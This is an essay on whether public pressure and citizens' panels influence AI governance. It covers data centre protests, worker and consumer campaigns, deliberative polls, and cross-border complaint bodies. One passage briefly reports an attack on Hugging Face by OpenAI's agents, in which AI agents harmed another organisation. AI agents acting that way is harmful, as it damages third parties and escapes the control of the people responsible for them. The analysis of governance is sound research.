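A law's supporters may want it for different reasons. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits. A safety campaigner could support such a bill for the outside checks and a developer for the legal protection, so its passage would not show which of them had persuaded the legislature.

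The industry thinks state laws matter. The political network Leading the Future wants one federal framework to replace them, and Trump has tried to stop states from making their own. The public mood has made it harder to block state regulation. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he then supported the kind of state regulation that its funders oppose.

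### Opposition to data centres

Data centres provide the best evidence that protest can change a decision, although counts of its successes vary because researchers count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, so its total includes short delays as well as cancellations. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same tracker's figures for the next quarter. Relae counts only cancellations, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) includes its figures. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) summarizes research by the firm SemiAnalysis on the effect of moratoriums, which are temporary bans that usually just stop officials from accepting new applications. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) includes an earlier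 count by Heatmap.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Projects called off after protests | 25, up from 6 in 2024 |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | 45, worth $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Projects cancelled after local opposition | 16, up from 7 a year earlier |
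| SemiAnalysis | To September 2026 | Projects that moratoriums will probably delay | 3, with 2.3 gigawatts of capacity |

These results are compatible because developers propose far more data centres than they build and can usually find another site when they lose one. Relae's 16 cancellations were still real defeats for developers. Local governments formally refused seven projects and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. SemiAnalysis expects American data centres with 38 gigawatts of capacity to open in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2026, and its forecast had hardly changed in a year. The moratoriums threaten about 6% of that capacity.

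SemiAnalysis also explains why moratoriums achieve so little. A moratorium does not cancel permits that a developer already has, and a short one may expire before the developer needs the next permit. Many are in places where developers have few plans to build. The 45 that Michigan communities had adopted affected almost no planned construction. In Texas, Brownsville's moratorium did not apply to a SpaceX data centre because the city had removed the site from its limits. The estimate leaves out a statewide pause on permits in Texas, which could matter more.

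Some delays on the other lists also had other causes. Developers were short of workers, gas turbines and grid connections, and a company that withdraws for one of those reasons may let protesters take the credit. The total has also grown partly because developers proposed more projects. In January 2026, activists or residents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres. Heatmap estimates that developers cancel about 40% of projects that face sustained opposition. This suggests that persistence matters, but residents may persist longest against the projects that were already weakest.

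Individual cases help to separate the effect of protest from these other causes. The best example is in Ashburn, Virginia, in a county that already has about 233 data centre buildings. Amazon paid $427 million for a university campus there, roughly four times its assessed value, and applied in July 2026 to build four data centres. Residents objected, and county officials disputed whether the zoning allowed the plan. In October Amazon agreed never to build data centres on the site and gave the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing (Freedom Bunker, *Data Center Alley Goes Dark*, 2026, citing a Washington Post report). Amazon had probably meant to build, since companies don't normally pay that much for land they don't plan to use. It gave up the plan partly to avoid a lawsuit over the zoning, but the county might not have fought over the zoning without public pressure. The county could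 also easily afford to refuse a data centre, because existing ones supply about 39% of its budget.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, reversed himself just as visibly. He had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in the summer of 2026 he ordered a stop to new permits for data centres. He was running for re-election while opposition was growing, and given his earlier promise, he probably wouldn't have done this without that pressure. But the state kept issuing some permits through an automatic system, which officials shut down only after the campaign group Public Citizen found out. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and won the election.

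Public pressure clearly failed in Hill County, Texas, which was among the first counties in the state to impose a one-year ban on data centres in rural areas. The developer sued, and the county withdrew the ban, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Residents had persuaded their officials, but the officials may not have had the legal power to impose the ban. Other places face the same difficulty, including Emporia, Kansas, where people voted for a ten-year moratorium while a court was still deciding whether the vote was legal.

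Protesters against data centres in Minnesota had little success until they turned to elections. City leaders had sometimes signed agreements with developers that kept details from the public, and most projects advanced despite the protests unless a court slowed them down. In Hermantown, councillors approved an important step for a Google-backed project in late October, days before the election. La Nación's *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers* (2026) reports that voters then removed one of those councillors and elected two members of the group fighting the data centre. The new councillors take office in January, so it is too early to say whether they can stop any projects.

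Similar pressure has worked outside the United States. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Google had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. The protest succeeded because the authorities could require a review, but it may only delay the work if the review goes well for Google.

### Employees and customers

Protesters have a harder task when they want to change the AI models themselves. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Dario Amodei proposed slowing development in an essay with nearly the same title, and at the end of November he delayed Anthropic's next model. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced him, but he also had other reasons to slow down. He had worried publicly about the dangers of AI for years, and he cited an attack on Hugging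 Face by OpenAI's agents, which also happened in July. Because he already partly agreed with his staff, his case is weak evidence that employees can make an executive act. The letter may still have helped by showing him that he would not lose his engineers by slowing down.

Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage, is a better test of public pressure because Google wanted the work. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it in 2018, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. By February 2025 employees had less leverage, and Google removed that promise from its principles. Five months later it won one of the Department of Defense's AI contracts.

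Consumers have had one partial success. In February 2026, OpenAI made an agreement with the Department within hours of the Department breaking with Anthropic. Many users called for a boycott and deleted ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Within days Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording to rule out the intentional surveillance of Americans. Apart from consumer pressure, OpenAI had little reason to reopen an agreement it had just announced, although employees and legal experts were also criticizing the deal.

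The boycott did not make OpenAI give up the contract, and it does not seem to have done lasting damage, since the company was reporting about a billion monthly users by the summer. The boycott was easy to join because switching to Claude took only a few minutes, but people who switched were moving their business from one frontier developer to another. That kind of boycott can punish a company for behaving worse than its competitors, but it cannot do much about something they all do.

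### Why local pressure works better

Local campaigns against data centres do better than campaigns to limit AI training, partly because people can't see a training run the way they can see a data centre, but mainly because of the law. Opponents of a data centre only have to persuade a council to refuse permission, but a company needs nobody's permission to train a model. People who want to limit training must first persuade a legislature to create the power to refuse. In Washington, that requires a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the Senate after the election. The industry can therefore prevent a law even if the public disagrees with it on most points.

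Congress has moved fastest where data centres affect household bills. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election cannot have prompted it, though it may have helped it advance. The bill would also change federal permitting, which developers may welcome.

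Opposition to data centres would slow AI itself if it caused a large enough shortage of computing power, which frontier models need in enormous amounts. There was no sign of such a shortage in 2026. Companies leased a record 13.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in North America between July and September, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Archie Hall, a journalist at The Economist quoted by Tom's Hardware, guesses that local bans affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them.

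### People in other countries

If Hall is right, a victory in Michigan could push the next data centre to another American state, or to a country where residents have less power to object. Mayors in several countries have signed a pact on managing data centres, but by late June no city in Southeast Asia had joined. Several cities there said that national policies or other complications prevented them, Fortune (2026) reported. The region's governments want the investment, and its six largest markets already have more than 2,000 data centres. In crowded Asian cities, developers are building 10- or 11-storey data centres close to homes, according to another Fortune (2026) report.

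The leasing figures do not yet show that American protests have moved data centre leasing overseas. By September 2026, leasing in every region had exceeded its total for 2025, but third-quarter leasing in North America was still about four times that in Asia and the Pacific. Rising demand is enough to explain this growth. Trump has threatened to penalize American companies that build data centres abroad, so the government might limit any move overseas.

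Pressure for rules on the models could do more for foreigners, because a model that a developer must test before release in the United States is the same one Australians will use. Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, writes that many people around the world hope the Democrats will end America's exceptional refusal to regulate AI. She also warns that a quick moratorium on data centres would not return power to public institutions. How much people abroad benefit depends largely on what the campaigners want. Americans who campaign about water and electricity bills have no reason to ask for anything that would help a Medicare patient in Sydney. The boycott of ChatGPT won a promise about surveillance that covers Americans, and New York's 72-hour rule requires developers to report to New York's officials. People abroad can benefit from such campaigns by accident, but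 they have no say in what the campaigners demand or when the campaigners settle.

### What would settle the question

The new Congress offers an unusually good test of whether public pressure changes what governments do. The outgoing Congress declined to pass legislation restricting AI, and Democrats plan to introduce many bills in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump can veto any of them. Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, still hopes to persuade him, telling NPR that the president "changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

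A law's passage would not by itself show that voters caused it. Anthropic already wants compulsory audits and a government power to block dangerous models, so a law with only those provisions might owe as much to one company's lobbying as to the public. The hacking incidents of 2026 could also have moved legislators. Provisions that burden every developer would be better evidence of public influence. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026) describes a bill by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that would make it easier for injured people to sue by classing AI systems as products. If Republicans from states with bitter fights over data centres voted for such a bill, and those from other states did not, public pressure would be the most likely explanation. The votes would be informative even if Trump vetoed the bill.

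Texas could settle the narrower dispute about data centres. The state has about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030, and Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on construction. SemiAnalysis has said that local bans do not worry it in the way that a strict statewide ban would in a place like Texas, if it covered even data centres that generate their own electricity. If Hinojosa imposes the moratorium, researchers can check whether companies cancel the planned data centres or build them in another state or country. The best evidence of whether public pressure affects companies' decisions about models would be internal records of why they delayed or changed a release, but outsiders are unlikely to see those unless a court or one of the new committee chairs demands them.

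## Do citizens' panels reach sound judgements, and does anyone act on them?

Protesters usually know what they want to stop, while a citizens' panel has to work out what should happen instead. Supporters of these panels believe ordinary people do this well when they have time and good information. Governments and companies can ignore a sound judgement or act on a poor one, so the quality of a panel's judgement and its effect need separate evidence.

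The quality of a panel's judgements is hard to measure because there is no known correct answer to how much risk people should accept from AI. Researchers can still check whether members learned anything, whether taking part changed their opinions, and whether a different panel would have agreed with them. Most of the evidence on panels about AI comes from deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after a briefing and discussion. Participants answer individually, whereas members of a citizens' assembly agree on joint recommendations.

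### Deliberative polls on AI

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the four polls below, three of them with Meta.

| Date | Subject | Where | Deliberated | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AI agents | United States, India | 503 | None mentioned in Stanford's summary |
| October 2025 | Colorado's AI law | United States, with a separate Colorado sample | 202 and 52 | 273 and 67 |
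| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | About 1,000 |
| October 2023 | Chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 |

Six companies, including Microsoft and the developer Cohere, took part in the November 2025 forum. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action. The forum asked how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Those questions leave out people an agent can affect even though they never use it, such as the Medicare patients.

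Most participants in a 2024 deliberation wanted to actively choose whether an AI agent remembers their past behaviour, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. They understood some facts about AI better after deliberating, but still found technical matters such as hallucinations (false statements that models produce) difficult. This difficulty is a reason not to ask a panel to set technical thresholds.

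*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that participants in the 2023 forum on chatbots became more opposed to chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. In the United States, opposition rose from 36% to 52%, and the average rating fell by 0.97 points on a scale of 0 to 10. The control group, which answered both surveys without taking part, also became more negative, so the forum itself accounts for only about 0.6 points of the fall. Without a control group, the study would have overstated the forum's effect by more than half.

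Chang and colleagues made the same comparison for 36 questions in each of the four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant effect of the forum, compared with about seven expected by chance. The forum changed some opinions, but on most questions it had no detectable effect. The Stanford researchers count the unchanged opinions as considered judgements too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, but if both changed and unchanged opinions count as considered judgements, almost no result could show that the method had failed.

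### What the polls cannot show

The people who took part in 2023 were unusually experienced with chatbots. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people to recruit them, and about 9% of those interviewed took part in the deliberations. The researchers weighted the results by age, sex and education and called the participants highly representative. Yet about 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while Pew Research Center surveys from the time found that only around one American adult in five had used ChatGPT.

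The control group is also less reliable than it looks. Stanford randomly assigns volunteers to deliberate or serve as controls, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three of its online polls. But in 2023 only 39% of those invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey, so the two groups were no longer a random split of the same people. Before anyone had deliberated, the German participants rated the use of people's online activity to personalize chatbots almost a point lower than the German controls did.

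A more serious gap is that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. Participants read background papers, watched videos, questioned experts and talked to each other, while the controls did none of this. An advisory committee checked the 2023 materials for balance, and outside groups did the same in 2025. There is also some evidence that the briefing did not simply push everyone the same way. Support for having chatbots draw on the views of international organizations, even where local views conflict, fell from 70% to 62% among Brazilians and rose from 47% to 55% among Spaniards.

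However, the share of participants who thought AI in general had a positive impact rose in all four countries, by almost nine points in Spain. More participants had also used a chatbot by the end. They may simply have learned what the technology can do, but a company that sells AI chose the countries and helped organize the weekend.

*California Considers*, a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab poll on the state's future, used a better design, with two control groups, only one of which saw the briefing video. Comparing the two groups can show the effect of the video alone. It can't show what effect a different video would have had, because that would require a second panel with a briefing by other people.

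The Global Assembly of 2021 provides even less evidence of this kind. Its 100 members, from about 50 countries, met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with no control group. The organizers asked how humanity could address "the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way", so a member who doubted that there was a crisis had to challenge the premise of the question. The members agreed on a declaration despite speaking dozens of languages, which shows that a global panel can work through interpreters, but nobody knows whether another 100 people would have written something similar. The assembly presented a first version of the declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November, but no government had promised to respond, and it had no clear effect on the negotiations.

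### Principles from the public for an AI model

The 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project is the best-known attempt to put public judgements into an AI model, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The organizers chose about 1,000 Americans to match the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed rules for the model on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They wrote more than 1,000 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers dropped statements that lacked broad support, merged duplicates and reworded the rest as principles for judging a model's answers.

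Anthropic then trained a model on this public constitution in two stages. First, the model criticized and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and the researchers trained it on the improved versions. Next, an AI system, rather than a person, compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and its choices served as the reward in further training.

About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, for instance for people with disabilities. According to Abiri, the resulting model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on the company's principles, and did equally well on language and reasoning. This shows that public principles need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the public judged well, because participants voted alone, without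 briefing or discussion, and the researchers decided how to turn their statements into principles.

The experiment had one small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the Claude 3 models. But the 79-page constitution of January 2026 does not mention the experiment, and Abiri complains that Anthropic's product staff ignored what its researchers had shown. Anthropic has since consulted far more people. According to Landemore, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, in one week in 2025, how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. This was useful market research, but it gave them no say in the model's rules.

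### What other companies did with the results

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from almost 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore writes that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its published rules for its models with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries. The company itself decided which disagreements to act on, and it changed some of the rules.

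Meta has the longest record with such panels and names one concrete result. It credits its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality with a "direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public spaces. Meta also promises to publish updates on what its forums have changed, but its pages on the two forums about AI agents, last revised in March 2026, list no changed decisions. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the results as support for "a vision for personalized AI", a product Meta already wanted to build. Participants had supported personalization on condition that users could see and control it.

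Even Alice Siu, who helps run the Stanford lab that conducts Meta's forums, wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) that a small group of people often decides the rules for AI behaviour "behind closed doors". She was responding to reports that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children until Reuters asked about them. The 2023 forum had discussed romance with chatbots at length. The control group, which received no briefing, still rated a proposal to limit chatbots to friendly companionship above 7 out of 10 in every country. Meta therefore had good evidence of what adults thought about romance with chatbots in general, but Reuters' enquiry did more to change the guidelines.

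Public bodies have not done much better on AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October 2025 poll, which tested proposals from Colorado's law on automated decisions. By July 2026 the state had replaced that law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the new bill grew out of a work group's proposal and that negotiators were under pressure from a federal lawsuit and a presidential order. The poll may have been useful to someone in those negotiations, but other influences were stronger. The European Commission convened about 150 EU citizens for three months to discuss democracy, with AI among the topics. It said their 23 recommendations would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission could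 keep that promise without adopting any of them.

### Ireland, France and South Korea

Older panels on other subjects have had much more influence. Ireland's first, the Convention on the Constitution of 2012 to 2014, combined 66 citizens drawn by lot with 33 politicians. The government promised to respond to each recommendation within four months and, if it accepted one, to say when it would hold a referendum. By the end of 2018 voters had approved two of the convention's proposals, allowing same-sex marriage and removing blasphemy from the constitution, and rejected a third, lowering the minimum age for presidents. The government never held a referendum on another proposal, to let 16-year-olds vote.

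The assembly that followed in 2016 had 99 citizens and no politicians, although it reported to politicians. On abortion, 64% of the members who voted wanted to allow it without restriction as to reasons. In May 2018, 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban. The two questions were not identical, but the similar results suggest that the members had judged public opinion better than the many politicians who had expected voters to be more cautious. A later assembly recommended changes to the constitution's clauses on the family and on women in the home, but in March 2024 voters rejected the government's versions by about two to one and three to one respectively. The assembly was only partly responsible for the defeat, because the government had weakened the recommended wording on care.

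President Emmanuel Macron promised much more to the French climate convention, whose 150 members began work in October 2019. He said he would pass their proposals on "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. They made 149, and in June 2020 he accepted 146. The government pointed to that number, but in February 2021 the members gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals. A month later Reporterre, an environmental news site, found that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals intact.

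The rule on domestic flights explains the difference. The convention proposed banning flights on routes that a train could cover in less than four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half, so a minister can call the proposal adopted while a member of the convention can say that the government gutted it.

Ireland's government promised less than France's but acted on more of what its panels proposed, probably because of the kind of question it asked. The Irish panels' most successful proposals were for single changes to the constitution, which needed a referendum, so the government could not quietly weaken them afterwards. The French government asked for a long list of measures and then chose among them. The Irish panels do not deserve all the credit, since campaigners had worked for decades to change the laws on marriage and abortion.

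The clearest case of a panel influencing a government comes from South Korea. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned in 2017 on a promise to stop the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but he left the decision to a deliberative poll and agreed to respect the result. After three months, 59.5% of the 471 participants voted to finish the reactors, and the government resumed construction within days. Moon's reversal is evidence that the poll influenced him, although the reactors were already nearly a third built and he may have welcomed an excuse to drop an expensive promise. The discussion also changed the balance of opinion less than the result suggests. Among participants who had taken a side at the start, 57% already favoured completion, and the undecided then split in much the same way. An ordinary survey could have predicted the outcome, but it would not have given Moon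 the same grounds for accepting it.

### The consultation before the Paris summit

Compared with these cases, the public consultations for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 had little visible effect. A coalition of universities and civil society groups collected more than 11,000 contributions from around the world. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro, whose institutions helped organize the consultations, write that the contributions were meant to inform the summit's discussions, but give no example of a decision that changed because of them. To show an effect, one would have to identify a commitment that contributors had asked for and governments had not already planned.

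The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's final declaration, so even a clause copied word for word from the public's contributions would not have committed the United States, the government with the most power over frontier developers. The consultations were also open to anyone who chose to take part, so we cannot tell from the 11,000 contributions what people who had never heard of the summit would have said.

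### Whether a panel can keep pace with AI

A panel's advice is of little use if the technology has changed by the time the panel reports. The table shows how long each panel took and how long it was before anyone acted on its advice.

| Panel | From first session to result | From result to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly, on abortion | 8 months | 11 months, to the referendum |
| French climate convention | 8 months | 14 months, to the main law |
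| Global Assembly | 11 weeks | No decision |
| South Korean poll | 3 months from the start of the process | A few days |
| EU panel on democracy | 3 months | None announced |
| Meta's 2023 forum | A weekend, then almost 6 months to the public report | None named |

A panel like the Irish assembly works too slowly to decide whether a particular AI model is safe to release. Anthropic released new versions of Opus, its most capable model line at the time, in May, August and November 2025, and developers did not slow down noticeably in the first half of 2026. At one version every three months, about six would have appeared between the Irish assembly's first meeting and the referendum on abortion. The subject on which advice is needed can also change. Meta's forum discussed chatbots in October 2023, and a year later the company needed advice about agents.

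Much of the delay occurs outside the discussion itself. The 2023 forum deliberated for two days but took almost half a year to publish its analysis, and the French government took longer to legislate than the convention took to write its proposals. An authority could save time by recruiting a standing panel in advance. Frazier's proposed council would be one, and the US government's testing body could recall it if the constitutions the council had chosen no longer suited new capabilities. A standing panel might even have time, within the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, to consider whether the risks that evaluators had found were acceptable, provided the developer let the panel see the findings.

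Some researchers hope to speed up deliberation by letting AI agents deliberate for people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent was the second choice, and it closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. However, people did not talk to each other in any of the three, and their satisfaction does not necessarily mean they judged well.

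The agents could also give people with a better model or a more aggressive prompt a larger say than their neighbours, a problem that a lottery is meant to reduce. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that simulated people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents running on Claude had more influence than those running on four rival models.

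Replacing the people altogether with AI agents works worse. Simulated panels are quicker, but for now they cannot substitute for real ones. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers built agents from the survey records of participants in the South Korean poll. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

Speed matters less for rules that a panel can settle in advance, such as a reporting deadline or a ban on chatbots that pretend to be human. These may need revising only every few years, and a panel can work at that pace.

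### A trial that would settle more

Existing cases only partly answer both questions, because nobody knows what a panel would have concluded after a different briefing, or what the authority would have done without a panel. A well-designed trial could answer both. A suitable subject would be the deadline for reporting security incidents under Australia's planned AI standards, because setting it requires weighing early warnings against false alarms but does not require deep technical knowledge.

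Before the trial, the minister would give the auditor-general a sealed record of the deadline she intended to set. Organizers would then draw two panels separately. People from the industry would write one panel's briefing, and the industry's critics would write the other's. A control group would read each briefing without discussion, and another would read nothing. If the two panels chose similar deadlines, say 48 and 72 hours, the briefing could not have determined the result. If one chose a day and the other a month, the organizers' choice of briefing would matter more than the members' judgement.

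The midpoint of the two deadlines would become law after 60 days unless the minister overruled it in parliament and gave her reasons. The panel would not need a mandate of its own because she would keep the final say, but she could no longer ignore it without explaining why. Afterwards the auditor-general would open the sealed record to check whether the panel had a measurable effect, such as moving the minister from 30 days to three, or had only confirmed her plan.

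One trial could be a fluke, so parliament would need to repeat it on perhaps a dozen questions. It could choose at random which results take effect by default and which are only advice, then compare how often ministers follow each kind. Parliament should also pick the questions, because a minister would probably offer only those whose outcome mattered little to her.

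## Can people hold powerful bodies to account across borders?

Australia's parliament can make a minister explain why she overruled a panel, but it can't make a company in San Francisco or a foreign government do the same. Since the 1990s, governments, unions and companies have set up bodies to hear complaints across borders, though almost none of the cases concern AI. Five have a record long enough to judge, and people have used them to challenge a development bank, governments that signed an environmental treaty, multinational companies, the brands that buy clothes made in Bangladesh, and Meta.

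### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads and dams. Since 1994 its Inspection Panel has taken complaints from groups of two or more people who say that a project has harmed them, or is likely to, because the Bank broke its own rules. Complainants must first have raised the problem with Bank staff. The Bank's board appoints the Panel's three members, who may never work for the Bank afterwards. The Panel registers the complaint, obtains management's reply and decides whether the case is eligible. If the board agrees to an investigation, the Panel visits the site and reports what it finds. The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) describe the current process.

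The Panel cannot order anyone to do anything. Management responds to its findings with an action plan, which the board approves. Since April 2016, management has also reported on its progress twice a year, and the Panel publishes those reports, according to the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). If management delays, only the board can insist that it act. In the year to June 2025, the Panel recommended for the first time that an action plan be verified, in a case from Togo, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*. For three decades, therefore, the board had largely relied on management's word that it was correcting its own mistakes.

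By May 2026 the World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries. That is about six a year, though the bank's projects affect many millions of people. Most complaints do not lead to an investigation. Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank* reports that the Panel had received 128 complaints by its 25th anniversary and was on its 36th investigation.

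Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, law professors who helped set up the World Bank's Inspection Panel, call the Bank's complaint bodies a "mixed success" in Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). They count a complaint about a road project in Uganda among the successes. Residents said construction workers had sexually abused girls, and the Bank cancelled its funding for the project in December 2015. The Bank later tightened its rules on protecting women and children near its projects, which may help others but came too late to protect those girls.

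One cited example of failure involves the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles complaints about the World Bank Group's lending to private companies. The CAO found that the group's private lending arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), had broken its rules over a coal power station in India, and the IFC ignored the finding. People living nearby sued the IFC in Washington. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the IFC's claim to near-total immunity, but lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at issue had taken place mainly in India.

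CAO (2025) describes a better recent record. It handled 63 cases in the year to June 2025 and closed 18, five of them through agreements between the parties. IFC included 88% of CAO's compliance recommendations in its action plans, but that doesn't guarantee it will carry them out. The Bank's board is now considering whether to merge its complaint bodies. Bradlow and Hunter warn that a badly planned merger could make these bodies less independent, and they want to keep a panel of three because management could more easily pressure one person.

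### The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people the right to environmental information, a say in environmental decisions and access to courts. It has 48 parties, nearly all of them in Europe and Central Asia. Any member of the public or campaign group can complain free of charge to its compliance committee that a government has broken these promises. They don't have to be citizens of the country concerned, so a German can complain about a Czech power station.

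The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee has nine unpaid legal experts. When they decide whether a complaint is admissible, they consider whether the person could have gone to a national court. Landmark Chambers' *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* discusses this rule. The experts then exchange letters with the government, hold a hearing, and publish findings and recommendations. If the government does not accept the findings and recommendations, they go to the Meeting of the Parties, which all the member governments attend every four years. The meeting can declare a country in breach, caution it, or suspend its rights under the treaty, according to Clement's *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*.

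The Aarhus compliance committee had received 210 complaints from the public by October 2024, according to Clement. About 35% of complaints have been inadmissible or ended without findings, according to Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*. By March 2025 the committee had adopted more than 90 findings, not all of them against the government concerned. Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, credits the findings with limiting legal costs in Britain, improving public participation in Czech environmental assessments, and widening campaign groups' rights to challenge German authorities and EU bodies. Ebbesson (2025), in *Ten years a chair*, also thinks the committee has improved compliance. Bechtel works for ClientEarth, a group of lawyers who have an interest in the committee's survival, and Ebbesson used to run the committee. But the changes in the law are easy to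 check. For instance, the EU amended its rules on access to justice in 2021 after the committee criticized them.

Lawyers disagree about how binding the findings are. Schneider and Andrusevych (2026), in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025*, treat a finding as legally binding once the meeting has endorsed it. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg call findings "not directly legally binding" and think endorsement makes them the states' agreed interpretation of the treaty. In an older view, described in *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020), they are soft law, which influences states without obliging them. The disagreement matters when governments delay or refuse endorsement. In 2021 the EU insisted on postponing the endorsement of findings that it had denied the public proper access to justice over state aid, the subsidies that governments pay to companies. Bechtel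 describes this as the second time the EU had sought special treatment.

Britain went further in November 2025. The committee had just found, in a case brought by Friends of the Earth, that Britain broke the convention by not consulting the public on the bill that took it out of EU law (*UN committee finds UK breached Aarhus rights*, 2025). Day reports in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* that Britain refused to endorse this finding and, on the morning of the meeting, also rejected the follow-up to a much older finding on the high cost of going to court. The costs dispute began with complaints made in 2013, and the meetings of 2017 and 2021 had both recorded that Britain was in breach, according to Wiglaw (2026).

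Accounts of what happened next differ. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg write that Britain, with EU support, tried to put off all discussion of the committee's findings until 2029. The Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) describes an EU proposal to postpone only the latest findings, until 2026, because governments had not had time to study them. The meeting ultimately postponed only the decision on Britain. When the committee asked Britain for a compliance plan in April 2026, the government replied that it did not owe one because the meeting had not endorsed the decision. A country can therefore block a decision against itself and then use the lack of a decision to justify not acting.

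The committee's other weakness is a lack of money. In early 2025 it had two full-time staff and was finishing cases filed between 2015 and 2017. Contributions are voluntary, and at the November meeting the EU successfully proposed keeping them that way, although only about $20,000 was available for 2026. Martins (2026), in *Aarhus Convention*, accuses governments of deliberately underfunding the convention. The UN's general shortage of cash is a more innocent explanation for part of the shortfall, but a government that dislikes the committee's findings has no reason to fund quicker decisions.

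### Complaints to the OECD's contact points

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, publishes guidelines on how multinational companies should treat workers, consumers and the environment. Each of the 52 governments that follow them must run a national contact point, an office that hears complaints. Anyone in the world may complain about a company that operates "in or from" one of these countries, even if the harm occurred in a country that never signed up.

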